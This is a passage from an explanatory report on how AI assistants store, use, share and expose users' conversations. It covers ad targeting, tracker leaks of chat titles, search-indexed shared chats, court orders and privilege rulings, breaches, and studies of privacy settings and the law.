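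The argument about free access supports having ads, but it doesn't show that OpenAI needs people's memories to choose them. Ads matched to the current conversation could also pay for free use, though they might earn less. Christakis objects most to the default, because people who never open the settings get ads based on their past. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Axios that without strong privacy protections, the incentive to make money from the information a system holds about people "will be hard to resist".

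### Advertising at Meta, Google and xAI

Meta goes further than OpenAI in that it can use conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, including some held through its smart glasses, to personalise content and ads across its services. According to Axios, Meta excludes certain sensitive topics, including health, politics and religion, from ad personalisation.

Like the rules that keep health out of memory, this exclusion can miss indirect clues, such as a question from Nora about paying her rent on a reduced income. Meta has also begun to introduce an Incognito Chat mode, in which its servers are meant to process questions without storing data.

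Google says in its October notice that it doesn't use Gemini chats to show ads and will tell users if this changes. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, said in January that Google had "no plans whatsoever" for ads in Gemini. Google can wait because search advertising already pays for much of its business. But the trade magazine Adweek had reported in December that Google was telling advertisers to expect ads in Gemini during 2026. xAI's owner, Elon Musk, said in August 2025 that marketers would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions, though Christakis found no disclosed ads in Grok by February.

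In the EU, the Digital Services Act bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling with special-category data, even if the user consents. Any company that wanted to sell ads there based on intimate conversations would first need a reliable way to exclude such data.

### The rules for five assistants

The table draws on OpenAI's and Google's current pages, McNeal's report on Gemini, Christakis's findings on Claude and on ChatGPT's ads, and King and colleagues' findings on Copilot and Meta AI. Copilot's retention period comes from Microsoft, and Meta's advertising rule comes from Axios.

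| Assistant | Rules as of | Training default | Retention | Human review | Use in advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | October 2026; ads February 2026 | On, with an opt-out | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | For abuse, support and legal matters, and for training unless the user opts out | Yes, on Free and Go in the US test |
| Gemini | October 2026, with November changes | On with Keep Activity; separate opt-out being introduced | 18 months by default; about two months with history off; reviewed chats up to three years | For safety and to improve models | No |
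| Claude | February 2026 | On, with an opt-out | Up to five years with training on, 30 days with it off; flagged chats up to two years | For safety, and to improve Claude depending on settings and feedback | No |
| Copilot | May 2025; retention 2026 | On, with an opt-out | 18 months by default | Not specified | Outside the scope of both studies |
| Meta AI | May 2025; ads August 2026 | On, with no clear opt-out | As long as Meta considers necessary | Contractors review some chats | Yes, except for certain sensitive topics |

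Copilot's and Meta AI's training rules are the oldest in the table and the likeliest to have changed.

These rules apply to personal accounts. OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces unless the organisation agrees, and King and colleagues found that companies typically treat business customers this way. They criticise this as a two-tier system, because ordinary users must find a setting to get the protection that organisations have by default.

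## Who outside the provider can obtain the history?

Parts of Nora's history can reach outsiders even if the provider follows its own rules. Other companies' code runs on the assistant's website, anyone with a sharing link can open the linked chat, and courts can order the provider to hand over records. Thieves, partners and relatives may get the history without asking the provider.

### How trackers read a conversation

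Most commercial websites contain *trackers*, pieces of code from companies such as Google and Meta that record what visitors do. Site owners use them to count visitors and measure whether their advertising works. On a shop's website, a tracker typically reads the page's address and title, which might be "Men's running shoes". On an assistant's website, the title is often a summary of the conversation that the model writes for the user's chat list, which in Nora's case might be "Sick leave letter for depression".

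*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) followed this process with a modified browser that logs what each script reads and sends. The tracking scripts collected conversation titles by the same methods they use on any other site. The researchers ran their tests from the eastern United States in May 2026 and accepted cookies whenever a site asked. Of the 42 chatbots they tested, 21 sent conversation titles to trackers and nine sent the user's exact words.

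A title reveals more when the recipient knows whose it is. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) points out that chatbot users are often signed in, so trackers can receive names and email addresses as well as cookies. Some sites send a *hash* of the email address, a string of characters computed from it. The address is hard to work out from the hash alone, but Meta can hash every address in its own records and look for a match.

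Of the 21 chatbots that leaked titles in the test by Bekos and colleagues, 19 also sent the user's email address, sometimes hashed, to a tracker. Fifteen of them sent both the address and the conversation data to the same company. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both in the same request to Meta and to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Some health chatbots passed on the words of a test user who described feeling anxious and sleeping badly.

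The worst leaks came mainly from smaller services. *Tracking Conversations* tested 20 chatbots with the prompt "pregnancy test near me" and found that three of them, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent the full text of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, an analytics tool.

### Nine leading assistants

*Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker*, by Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, is the most detailed study of the leading assistants. Most of the researchers work at IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid. They tested the websites of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Mistral's Le Chat and Meta AI, and eight of the Android apps. They typed health questions in Spain in May 2026 and recorded the network traffic, according to Rijo's *6 of 9 AI chatbots pass chat titles or links to trackers* (2026). They varied the cookie choice, the account type and whether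 they shared the conversation. They analysed each combination only once because pilot runs had given the same result every time.

All nine services contacted at least one advertising or tracking company. Six websites and three apps also passed on data from the conversation, such as its address, title or text. Zahn reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok* that Grok, Gemini and Le Chat sent titles. ChatGPT's website sent the conversation's ID to Datadog, which monitors how well software is running.

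The table shows what four of the websites sent, drawn mainly from MacSouverain's *Ton IA parle aux régies pub, coupe son micro* (2026).

| Assistant | Conversation data and recipients | Effect of refusing cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Address and title to Meta, TikTok, X and Google | Stops it for the user's own chats |
| Perplexity | Address, with the user's email, to Datadog | None |
| Claude | Address, with the user's email, to Intercom; conversation ID to Datadog | Stops Datadog but not Intercom |
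| Le Chat | Address and title, with the user's email, to Intercom | No option to refuse |

Anthropic classifies cookies from Intercom, a supplier of customer support software, as necessary, so users can't refuse them. Perplexity's Android app sent guests' typed text to Wingify, which helps developers compare versions of an app.

Grok disclosed the most. When someone opened a shared Grok conversation and accepted cookies, Meta and TikTok received its title and latest question, and TikTok also received an image of the conversation. In the published example, the image shows a question about a biopsy result. The person who opens the link decides whether to accept cookies, so the person who wrote the question can't prevent the disclosure by refusing them.

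If Claude users accept all cookies, Anthropic's servers forward information about their activity to 11 platforms, including Facebook, LinkedIn, TikTok and Google. Because this data travels between servers, browser ad blockers can't stop it and researchers can't observe it directly. LeakyLM, the project's website, bases the list of recipients on a configuration file that Claude's website loads. The file blocks conversation titles from being passed on, and the researchers never saw Claude send one.

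### What refusing cookies or paying changes

Refusing cookies left 80.8% of the outside services active, according to Rijo. Many of these services never received conversation data, so the figure doesn't measure how much of that data kept flowing. More usefully, Cornelißen (2026) reports in *KI-Chats geben Gesprächsdaten an Tracker weiter* that five websites sent conversation addresses to trackers, three of them without the user's consent to cookies.

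Cornelißen also reports that the researchers found no clear difference between free and paid accounts. On Android, most users don't get a cookie banner, and accepting the terms of use turns everything on.

A tracker that has a conversation's address can't always read the conversation. Claude and ChatGPT show an unshared chat only to its owner, but Grok's links were open to anyone by default, as were conversations that people held on Perplexity without an account. The blogger ndurner, in *LeakyLM*, a critique of the project's first report, argues that only Grok and some Perplexity settings could have given trackers access to conversations. That correction is fair for addresses, but a title such as "Early Parkinson's Disease Symptoms", which Grok gave one test chat, reveals a good deal even without the rest of the conversation.

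The researchers have no evidence that any tracking company read the chats. But when they planted test links in Grok conversations, visitors from 70 internet addresses in 14 countries opened them over the following hours and days. Something, possibly an automated program, had evidently obtained the text of those conversations.

The results also depend on the date and place of the test. The IMDEA team's first report, in May, said that ChatGPT sent titles to Google Analytics, but the September version doesn't list ChatGPT among the services that sent titles. Bekos and colleagues, testing from the United States, found that ChatGPT sent titles to Meta and that DeepSeek sent them to ByteDance. By their second experiment, ChatGPT and Grok had removed the trackers.

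Perplexity stopped sending conversation addresses to Meta on 3 April 2026, three days after users filed a class action in the United States. OpenAI added a passage about outside trackers to its privacy policy in August, though the researchers don't know whether their work prompted it. The researchers notified xAI on 17 April and had received no reply by September, when Grok's links were still public. Spain's data protection authority asked for a discussion among EU regulators in June, but the study doesn't report the outcome.

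### Shared conversations in search results

Most assistants let users share a conversation with a friend or colleague through a link. Cornelißen reports that on all nine services, anyone with such a link could open the chat without logging in. If someone posts the link on a public page, a search engine may find it.

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT also offered a checkbox that made a shared chat "discoverable" by search engines. OpenAI removed it in early August after journalists found thousands of personal conversations through Google. Later that month, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, though Grok had not given users that choice. Some users of the Meta AI app also seemed not to realise that summer that they were posting conversations to a public feed, even though the app showed a disclaimer (Horne, 2026, *Ever shared a Claude chat?*).

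For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected about 100,000 shared ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini conversations from search engines and web archives that August. A language model classified 8% of them as containing private information that posed a risk. Of these, 49% contained identifiers and 40% locations, but only 3% contained health information and 3% access tokens or similar credentials. The model was right in 77.5% of the cases that experts checked, so the 8% is a rough estimate. The rate could well be higher among unshared conversations, since people who share a chat usually expect somebody to read it.

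In longer conversations, 60% of the disclosures came in the last quarter of the chat, so someone who checks only the beginning before sharing could easily miss them. If Nora shared her finished letter with her sister through a link to the chat, her sister might also see Nora's complaint about her manager and every draft.

Shared Claude chats also appeared in Google's results in July 2026. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats, including resumes and health details, showed up* reported at least 200 of them. Anthropic said it had not given search engines a list of the links, and that search engines could find them only after users posted them publicly.

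*Indexed Claude Chats Show Why Disallow Is Not Noindex* (Southern, 2026) gives a technical reason why Anthropic's precautions failed. Each shared page carried an instruction not to list it in search results, but a separate file blocked Google from opening the pages, so Google couldn't read that instruction. Google can still list the address of a page it hasn't opened if it finds the address elsewhere. To keep such a page out of the results, a provider has to let Google open it so that it can read the instruction.

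The links appear to have since disappeared from Google's results. But removing a page from a search engine doesn't delete the page or any copies, and Mollaeefar and colleagues found many of the conversations they studied in public web archives. Users can cancel a link, which stops new visitors from opening the original page.

### Court orders for millions of chats

The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. The newspaper wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and argued that OpenAI was losing evidence whenever users deleted their chats. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate" ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

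The order covered personal accounts and temporary chats, but not Enterprise or Edu accounts. One user tried to join the case and called the order a mass surveillance programme. Wang rejected that description because the order only required a private company to keep data for a lawsuit. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, but it still had to hold the chats it had already preserved. Nora's letter, written in December 2026, falls outside that order, though another court could issue a similar order.

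The newspapers also asked for the conversations themselves. OpenAI had offered a random sample of 20 million from December 2022 to November 2024, then proposed to hand over only those that matched certain search terms. It said more than 99.99% of the sample had nothing to do with the case. In November 2025, Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample after removing identifying details, and Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Stein reasoned that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike people whose phones the police tap.

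OpenAI held tens of billions of conversations. If the total was 20 billion, each chat had a one in 1,000 chance of being in the sample, but someone with 400 chats would have had about a one in three chance that at least one was included. A confidentiality order limits who can see the sample and what they may do with it, which makes public exposure unlikely. Removing names gives weaker protection when a conversation is about a particular employer and illness.

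### Is a conversation with an assistant privileged?

Legal privilege lets people keep certain communications, such as those with their lawyer, out of court. In *United States v. Heppner*, a defendant in a fraud case had used Claude to work out his defence and later sent the resulting documents to his lawyers. The FBI found the documents when it searched his home. In February 2026 Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use them.

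Rakoff gave three main reasons: Claude is not a lawyer, Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose conversations to the authorities, and the defendant had not used Claude at his lawyers' direction. Sending the documents to a lawyer afterwards didn't make them privileged. Rakoff left open whether the result would have been different if the lawyers had told the defendant to use Claude.

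In the same month, a court in Michigan ruled in *Warner v. Gilbarco* that a woman representing herself against her former employer did not have to show it her ChatGPT prompts. The judge applied a separate rule, which protects materials people prepare for a lawsuit unless they disclose them to an opponent. He considered ChatGPT a tool rather than a person, so using it did not count as disclosure.

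The two decisions concern different kinds of protection, and neither binds courts elsewhere. They wouldn't do much to protect Nora's request for a sick-leave letter, because she didn't write it to get legal advice or prepare a case. If she later sued her employer, the employer could ask her to hand over the conversation as evidence.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an "AI privilege" in June 2025, while the company was fighting the preservation order. He argued that talking to an AI should be like talking to a doctor or a lawyer. His argument has some merit, since many people use assistants because they can't afford either, and fear of a lawsuit could discourage them from asking for help.

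But doctors and lawyers owe their clients duties that come with the privilege, including confidentiality, and Christakis notes that nothing like professional secrecy governs assistants. A privilege covering every conversation would also hide evidence of fraud or threats that the same person might have left in an ordinary email. OpenAI also has an interest in keeping chats out of court, because people who sue it often rely on them. Giving the privilege to the user would address the concern about OpenAI's interest, since the user could choose to release the chat. Limiting the privilege to requests for medical, legal or emotional help would address part of the concern about hidden evidence, but courts would have to decide which conversations qualify. Neither version would stop a provider from using the conversation or sending its title to a tracker.

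### Warrants

Police usually need a warrant to get the content of someone's messages from an American provider, so they must persuade a judge that the records probably contain evidence of a crime. They can often get basic account details by meeting a lower standard. In October 2025, Forbes reported the first known federal warrant requiring OpenAI to identify a user from their prompts. A suspect in a child abuse investigation had described the two prompts, both harmless, to an undercover agent.

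Such requests were rare before then. In the second half of 2024, OpenAI reported disclosing data from 132 accounts in response to 71 government requests, which is few compared with its hundreds of millions of users. Requests have probably increased since, as people use assistants more and investigators learn what the records contain.

Police can also find conversations on a suspect's phone or computer without asking the provider. In the Los Angeles Palisades fire case, prosecutors cited an image of a burning city that the defendant had asked ChatGPT to make months before the fire. Such records can be ambiguous, because many people ask for pictures of disasters without intending to cause one.

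### Breaches and malicious extensions

The best-known leak from a leading AI assistant was small. In March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers active during a nine-hour period. OpenAI took ChatGPT offline and fixed the bug.

A breach at a supplier can also expose users' data. In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen data from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The data included names and email addresses of people who used OpenAI's service for developers, but no chats. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

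Services with weaker security have exposed far more. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone could open without a password. It held more than a million log entries, some containing chat histories. A year later, 404 Media reported that a researcher could access about 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of Chat & Ask AI, an app that gives access to other companies' models, because the developer had set up its database incorrectly. Users of such an app have to trust its developer as well as the company that made the model.

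These cases show that the data was exposed, not that it was stolen. Researchers found and reported both databases, and it is hard to tell whether anyone else had accessed them first.

Browser extensions can deliberately copy conversations, even when the provider's own security is sound. Bekos and colleagues mention a report of extensions that copied conversations from ten AI platforms. In December 2025, the security company Koi described one such extension, a free VPN called Urban VPN Proxy. It and its sister extensions had more than eight million users. An update in July added code that collected users' prompts and the assistants' replies whether or not the VPN was on. Google had given the extension a "Featured" badge, so a careful user could easily have considered it safe.

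Someone with a stolen password can also obtain the history. The security company Group-IB found saved ChatGPT logins in data that malicious software had taken from about 101,000 devices between June 2022 and May 2023. Anyone who bought a working login could have read the whole chat history. A second login step, such as a code on the user's phone, makes a stolen password less useful, but it doesn't stop a browser extension from reading the page after the user has logged in.

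### Partners, relatives and heirs

Someone who lives with Nora may not need any technical skill to obtain her history. For "A Stalker's Paradise" (2018), Diana Freed and colleagues interviewed 39 survivors of partner abuse and 50 professionals who work with them. Abusers often used ordinary features of phones and accounts. They sometimes had access because they had set up the device or forced their partner to reveal a password. Security measures designed to keep strangers out don't work well against a person who can log in as the user.

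The study predates today's assistants, and there is little evidence on how often abusive partners read chat histories. An assistant's memory would make searching a history quicker. Someone who had an unlocked phone for two minutes could ask the assistant what it has stored about the phone's owner instead of scrolling through months of chats. A survivor who had asked about shelters or divorce could be in danger if the answer mentioned it. Changing the password or deleting the history can help, but an abuser who checks the account regularly may notice the change.

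Shared accounts can reveal things by accident too. If Nora and her partner used one subscription, the assistant might bring up her illness while the partner was planning a holiday. In September 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls that let parents link their accounts to their teenagers' and change settings, but not read the conversations. Parents may receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress.

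Access after death depends on the country and on what the user arranged. The GDPR doesn't protect the data of people who have died, although member states may make their own rules. Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that parents could inherit access to their dead daughter's Facebook account, including her messages. Most American states have adopted a law that lets executors obtain the content of a person's electronic communications only if the person agreed, for example in a will. Under the same law, someone acting for a person who is too ill to decide can usually read such content only if the power of attorney explicitly mentions it. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for email and social media, and the rules don't fit assistants well because only one party to the conversation is a person.

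Relatives sometimes have strong reasons to want the records. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, found his conversations with ChatGPT on his phone and used them in a lawsuit against OpenAI. In another lawsuit that year, the estate of a woman killed by her son accused OpenAI of withholding the son's full chat history. Other people would want their conversations to stay private after their death, even from family they love. Unless they delete the history or leave instructions, a relative, a company or a court may decide who sees it.

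## Do notices and settings help people decide well?

Providers mostly respond to these risks by publishing notices and offering settings. This transparency could help Nora in three ways. It could inform her choice, for example by telling her that a reviewer might read her diagnosis. It could increase her trust in the company. It could also make the company accountable, because a regulator can compare what it promised with what it did.

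A notice can inform people, win their trust or give a regulator grounds to act without doing all three. BetterHelp, an online counselling service, told people who filled in its sign-up questionnaire that their answers would stay private. According to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), it then gave email addresses and information from the questionnaire to Facebook, Snapchat and others for advertising. The promise misinformed people and probably won their trust, but it also gave the FTC grounds to act, and in 2023 BetterHelp agreed to pay $7.8 million. Gemini's warning about human reviewers informs people but may well make them trust Google less. A regulator can also enforce a privacy policy even if no user has read it.

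### Flagging details before a message is sent

Most of the students in the experiment by Nezhad and colleagues ignored privacy until a panel interrupted them. When they pressed "send", the panel appeared and listed any names, email addresses, phone numbers, postal addresses, dates of birth and social security numbers in the message. It offered to replace each one with a label or a fake value, and could also make addresses and birth dates less specific.

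Three students masked everything the panel flagged and five masked some of it. One sent everything unchanged, and the last barely used the chatbot. Four also began removing details by hand before sending their messages.

The researchers left health and financial details off the panel's list to see whether students would look for them. Only one did. Four others noticed unflagged details, such as a bank account number, or said there might be some, but did nothing about them. A note on the panel warned that its list might be incomplete, and two students even praised the note. A panel like this would have flagged Nora's name and date of birth but not her depression.

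The panel also had shortcuts to the memory and training settings, and five students used at least one. A sixth said "I would opt out of this", then read the description, which matched ChatGPT's own, and left training on. Nezhad and colleagues note that this description explains the benefits of sharing data but doesn't immediately mention the risks. In *Gone in 15 Seconds*, Acquisti, Adjerid and Brandimarte (2013) warned that simple framing can cancel out the effect of a privacy notice.

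All ten students used the panel in their second session, so some of the change could have come from practice. In a follow-up paper, *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested whether the same students had learned anything lasting by surveying them at least a week before the sessions and again at least a week after. When asked how they could protect sensitive information, three students mentioned masking details in the first survey and all ten did in the second. But the number who mentioned leaving information out fell from ten to four. The students may have just listed the methods they had seen most recently, and the surveys didn't measure whether they used any of them.

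### A larger test

Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, tested a similar idea on 188 people. A chatbot interviewed them about using AI in job interviews, which some applicants hide from employers. Afterwards, one group could edit the transcript freely, a second could do the same with an AI tool that highlighted identifying details and suggested replacements, and a control group couldn't edit it.

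The tool's users removed 41% of the identifying details. People who edited freely increased them by almost 3%, because some added to their answers. Yet the two groups felt almost equally in control of their privacy (4.1 and 3.9 on a five-point scale, not a significant difference). Answer quality also stayed about the same.

The final transcripts make the tool look more effective than it was. They contained 0.11 identifying details per message in the tool group and 0.25 in the control group, but the tool group had removed 41% of its details, which implies that it started at only about 0.18. People who had disclosed the most removed the smallest share, 36% on average, compared with 62% for those who had disclosed the least.

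Everyone who could edit also agreed to give the researchers the original transcript, so the researchers received the removed details anyway. An assistant's provider receives each message when the user sends it, so it wouldn't need to ask for the original. A warning after the conversation can still help someone about to share a link to it, but it can't keep the information from the provider.

### Which settings reassure people?

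Settings could also affect what people are willing to discuss. In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 354 Americans who used chatbots for emotional or social support at least monthly. Each person considered four of nine privacy or security settings. For each setting, they imagined a new chatbot that had it and rated how it would change their willingness to use the chatbot, their sense of protection and how helpful they expected the chatbot to be.

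The table shows odds ratios. A value of 0.25 means the odds of a higher rating were a quarter of those for the option to delete a conversation.

| Setting | Willingness to use | Sense of protection | Expected helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a conversation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete the account and its data | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.74 |
| Chat without saving | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| Use without logging in | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
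| Choose whether chats are private or shareable | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Turn memory on or off | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| Require a second login step | 0.40 | 1.05 | 0.57 |
| Opt out of training | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Process chats on the user's device | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.31 |

These ratings seem to reflect how easily people understood each setting more than how much it would protect them. Processing on the device can keep a conversation from reaching the provider, but it was the setting participants were least willing to use. One thought it meant continuing a chat on another device, and another thought it would make the chatbot faster. Deletion ranked near the top, though the audit by Jarin and colleagues found that ChatGPT could still state some facts two days after users deleted them.

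The opt-out from training gave people the weakest sense of protection. It alerted some of them to the possibility that a company might train on their conversations unless they objected. But the odds ratios only compare the settings with one another, so they don't show that people would feel safer if the company trained on their chats and offered no opt-out. Kwesi and colleagues nevertheless sometimes write as if a low ratio meant that a setting had put people off.

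About a third of participants (116) said that privacy settings, especially deletion, would let them be more honest. A similar number (121) doubted that the settings would work as promised, and 40 people said both. Kwesi and colleagues suggest describing settings by their results, such as "Your conversations never leave your device", and showing people what data remains after they delete something. The survey didn't test either idea, and it measured what people said they would do rather than what they told a chatbot.

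Better information may not be enough to help people decide well. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) reports that people who knew a lot about chatbots' data practices weren't reliably more worried or careful. Several had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because Anthropic said at the time that it wouldn't link data from different sessions. Claude now has memory too, so even a well-informed choice can go out of date.

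### The control paradox

Feeling in control can lead people to take more risks. *Misplaced Confidences* (Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, 2013) compares this to drivers who drive more recklessly when wearing a seat belt, and tests the idea in three survey experiments with students.

In the first, 132 students answered personal questions for a planned campus networking site. The researchers told half of them that the site would publish every profile, and the rest that it would publish half of the profiles, chosen at random. Although the second group's profiles were half as likely to be published, that group answered only 61.5% of the intrusive questions, compared with 80.8% in the first group. The researchers attribute this to the random selection taking away students' sense of control over publication. But the students may also have found the random selection odd and trusted the site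 less as a result.

A second experiment, with 200 students, also varied the audience. Students answered fewer intrusive questions if professors could also see their profiles, but the professors' access made much less difference when publication was certain. Control over whether to release the information seems to have distracted students from who would read it.

The third experiment gave people more control instead of less. Researchers asked 134 students about behaviour such as stealing and drug use. Some were told that answering a question meant agreeing to have the answer published, while others could tick a box to allow publication. Students with a box published more. Everyone who had a single box for all their answers ticked it. One group also had boxes for their gender, age and country of birth, and everyone in it ticked those too, though such details make a person much easier to identify.

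Under the privacy calculus, disclosing more makes sense when the risk really falls. Suppose a setting halves the chance that each fact Nora shares will leak, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, and she responds by sharing three times as many facts, each equally harmful. Her expected harm rises by half (3 × ½ = 1.5), but she may still gain overall if the answers improve enough. The danger is a setting that makes her feel safer than she is, as happened to the student in Nezhad's study who stopped removing names after turning off training and memory.

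Later studies partly support the paradox. *Order of Control and Perceived Control over Personal Information* (2020), a review of experiments, found that people who felt more in control generally disclosed more. But settings can remind people of a risk. In *The Hidden Cost of Accommodating Crowdfunder Privacy Preferences* (2014), an experiment on a real fundraising site, visitors were about 4.9% more likely to contribute when the site waited until after payment to ask whether they wanted to hide their details.

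A product's design can have a similar effect without offering any control. Penn State researchers asked 216 people to sign up for a simulated fitness app. People found an interactive sign-up playful and worried less about privacy, although the researchers had expected it to make them stop and think. Trust and a sense of control don't always go together. In surveys of 486 people, *Designing Privacy Choice in Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems* found that participants sometimes trusted outside companies' services more for personalisation, but felt more in control with a single company's services when data was shared externally.

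None of these experiments measured whether the memory or training settings in ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude lead people to tell them more.

### Rights to see, correct and delete

European and Californian law give users rights that don't depend on the settings a company offers. The table summarises the rules for adults.

| | GDPR | California Consumer Privacy Act |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | One of several legal bases for ordinary data; health data needs explicit consent or another listed exception | Usually not required, but users can opt out of the sale or sharing of their data and limit some uses of sensitive data |
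| Access | Normally within one month, or three for complex requests | Within 45 days, or 90 if the company needs longer |
| Correction | Yes | Yes |
| Deletion | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, with exceptions, for data the company collected from the user |
| Inferences | Covered if they relate to an identifiable person | Covered if the company uses them to build a profile |

Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and informed, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. California law mostly lets a company start using data and leaves it to users to object.

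Loomba and Leong note that a wrong memory is an accuracy problem under the GDPR, which requires companies to keep personal data correct and up to date. They add that Californian law can regulate what a system concludes about a user as strictly as what the user said. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in Nowak (2017) that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, an assistant's conclusion that Nora is depressed would almost certainly be her personal data.

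Correcting an inference can still be difficult. Nora can disprove a record that she "is pregnant", but if the entry is "may be pregnant", the company could answer that it has accurately recorded a guess. Deletion is also uncertain in California. The state's attorney general said in 2022 that companies must disclose the inferences they hold about a person who asks, including inferences they generated themselves. But the right to delete covers only data collected *from* the consumer, so a Californian might be able to see and dispute an inference but not have it erased.

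An assistant's memory page may omit some of what the assistant has stored. Nora might learn more through an access request, but she would have to know that she can make one, and she couldn't easily check whether the reply was complete.

### Health information outside HIPAA

Whether the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) protects health information depends on who holds it. The act binds health insurers, most doctors and hospitals, and contractors that handle patient data for them. A company that offers an assistant directly to the public is usually none of these, though many Americans assume that HIPAA protects whatever they tell a chatbot about their health.

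In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which Kwesi and colleagues describe as an isolated space for health conversations with separate memories. Users in the United States could link their medical records to it. The separate space may keep a patient's antidepressants out of an unrelated chat about holidays, but it doesn't give OpenAI a hospital's legal duties. If she links a hospital record that lists the drugs, HIPAA still binds the hospital, but it doesn't bind OpenAI for the copy she chose to send. OpenAI would have duties under HIPAA if the hospital hired it to summarise the same record.

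Other American laws fill part of the gap. The FTC can punish deceptive promises, as it did with BetterHelp. Its Health Breach Notification Rule requires many health apps outside HIPAA to tell users about breaches, including disclosures users didn't authorise. Washington State's My Health My Data Act generally requires consent before a company collects health data it doesn't need for the service a person requested. The act also covers health information inferred from other data, so it could apply to a guess about someone's health based on their searches.

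Article 9 of the GDPR avoids this gap by protecting health data whoever holds it. Nora's diagnosis has the same special status in her chat history as in her doctor's files, although her doctor also has a professional duty to keep it confidential.

### What regulators have done

Enforcement against companies that make AI assistants has been uneven. Italy's data protection authority temporarily blocked ChatGPT in 2023. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis and for not informing people adequately. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. In 2025 the authority also fined Luka, which makes Replika, €5 million for similar failings and for not checking users' ages.

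California's case against Healthline, a health website, shows why a working opt-out matters more than a visible one. The state's attorney general alleged that after readers opted out, the site kept sharing their data with advertisers, including article titles that suggested a reader had a serious illness. In July 2025, Healthline agreed to pay $1.55 million. Readers who opted out had made an informed choice but couldn't see whether the opt-out had worked, so only an investigation could help them.

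In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet, to explain how their companion chatbots work and how they use personal information from conversations. The orders were part of an inquiry and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing. California went further with rules that took effect in January 2026, which require many businesses to assess the risks of processing sensitive personal information. Businesses must do this whether or not users read or click anything.

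Several states have also passed laws on chatbots and mental health. Illinois and Nevada ban AI from providing mental health treatment, and California requires suicide prevention protocols. Kwesi and colleagues note that such laws mostly cover services that claim to offer mental health care, so they leave out much of what people tell ChatGPT or Gemini. But in March 2026 the Trump administration proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and rely on parents to protect children through account controls.

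### How much should be left to users?

In *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, Christakis repeats his objection that warnings can shift responsibility onto users. He also asked five chatbots whether an unpublished academic idea could leak to other users. All five called the risk very low, then recommended precautions. DeepSeek advised users to assume that "anything you type could potentially be read by others". Someone who followed that advice strictly could not use an assistant for anything sensitive.

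The argument for letting users choose is that they want different things. Some of Kwesi's participants felt safer with a password-protected account because they feared a "snoopy spouse". Others felt safer without an account because nobody could link the conversation to them. Many wanted the chatbot to remember them so that they wouldn't have to start again each time. In a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, 45% of American adults said chatbot companies should never store health information. A ban on storing it would satisfy them but take a useful service away from others, such as people with a long illness who want to track their symptoms.

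John Stuart Mill defended a similar view of risk in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that others may warn a man who is about to cross an unsafe bridge, but should let him decide if he knows the danger and harm is not certain. This works because the man can understand the warning and see the alternatives. Nora can make a similarly informed choice when a panel highlights her date of birth and offers to remove it, but not when she reads in a notice that the company may share data with "service providers", because she doesn't know who they are or what they will receive. Mill's argument also covers only risks to the person who chooses, and Nora's complaint about her manager puts somebody else's privacy at risk.

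Letting users control memory and deletion therefore makes sense, provided that the settings do what their labels suggest. Rules that bind the company are better suited to security, the use of contractors and the handling of deleted data, which users can neither inspect nor negotiate. Defaults are harder to settle because somebody has to choose them for people who never open the settings. In the same Consumer Reports survey, only 5% of adults accepted the sale or sharing of their health information for purposes such as targeted advertising. A default that forbids this would suit nearly everyone, and the few who disagree could still choose to allow it.

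## Which safeguards hold without relying on the provider's word?

Most privacy settings rely on the provider's word. A user who turns off training on her chats, for example, can't see whether the provider leaves them out. Other safeguards require less trust because they keep information from reaching the provider or make it hard for its staff to read. Temporary chats require the most trust, and models that run on the user's own computer require the least.

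### Temporary chats

A temporary chat keeps a conversation out of history and memory, and normally out of training. It protects Nora from a partner who opens her account the following week. But it works only if the provider does what it promises, and the same is true of the instruction that stops an assistant from presupposing facts about its user.

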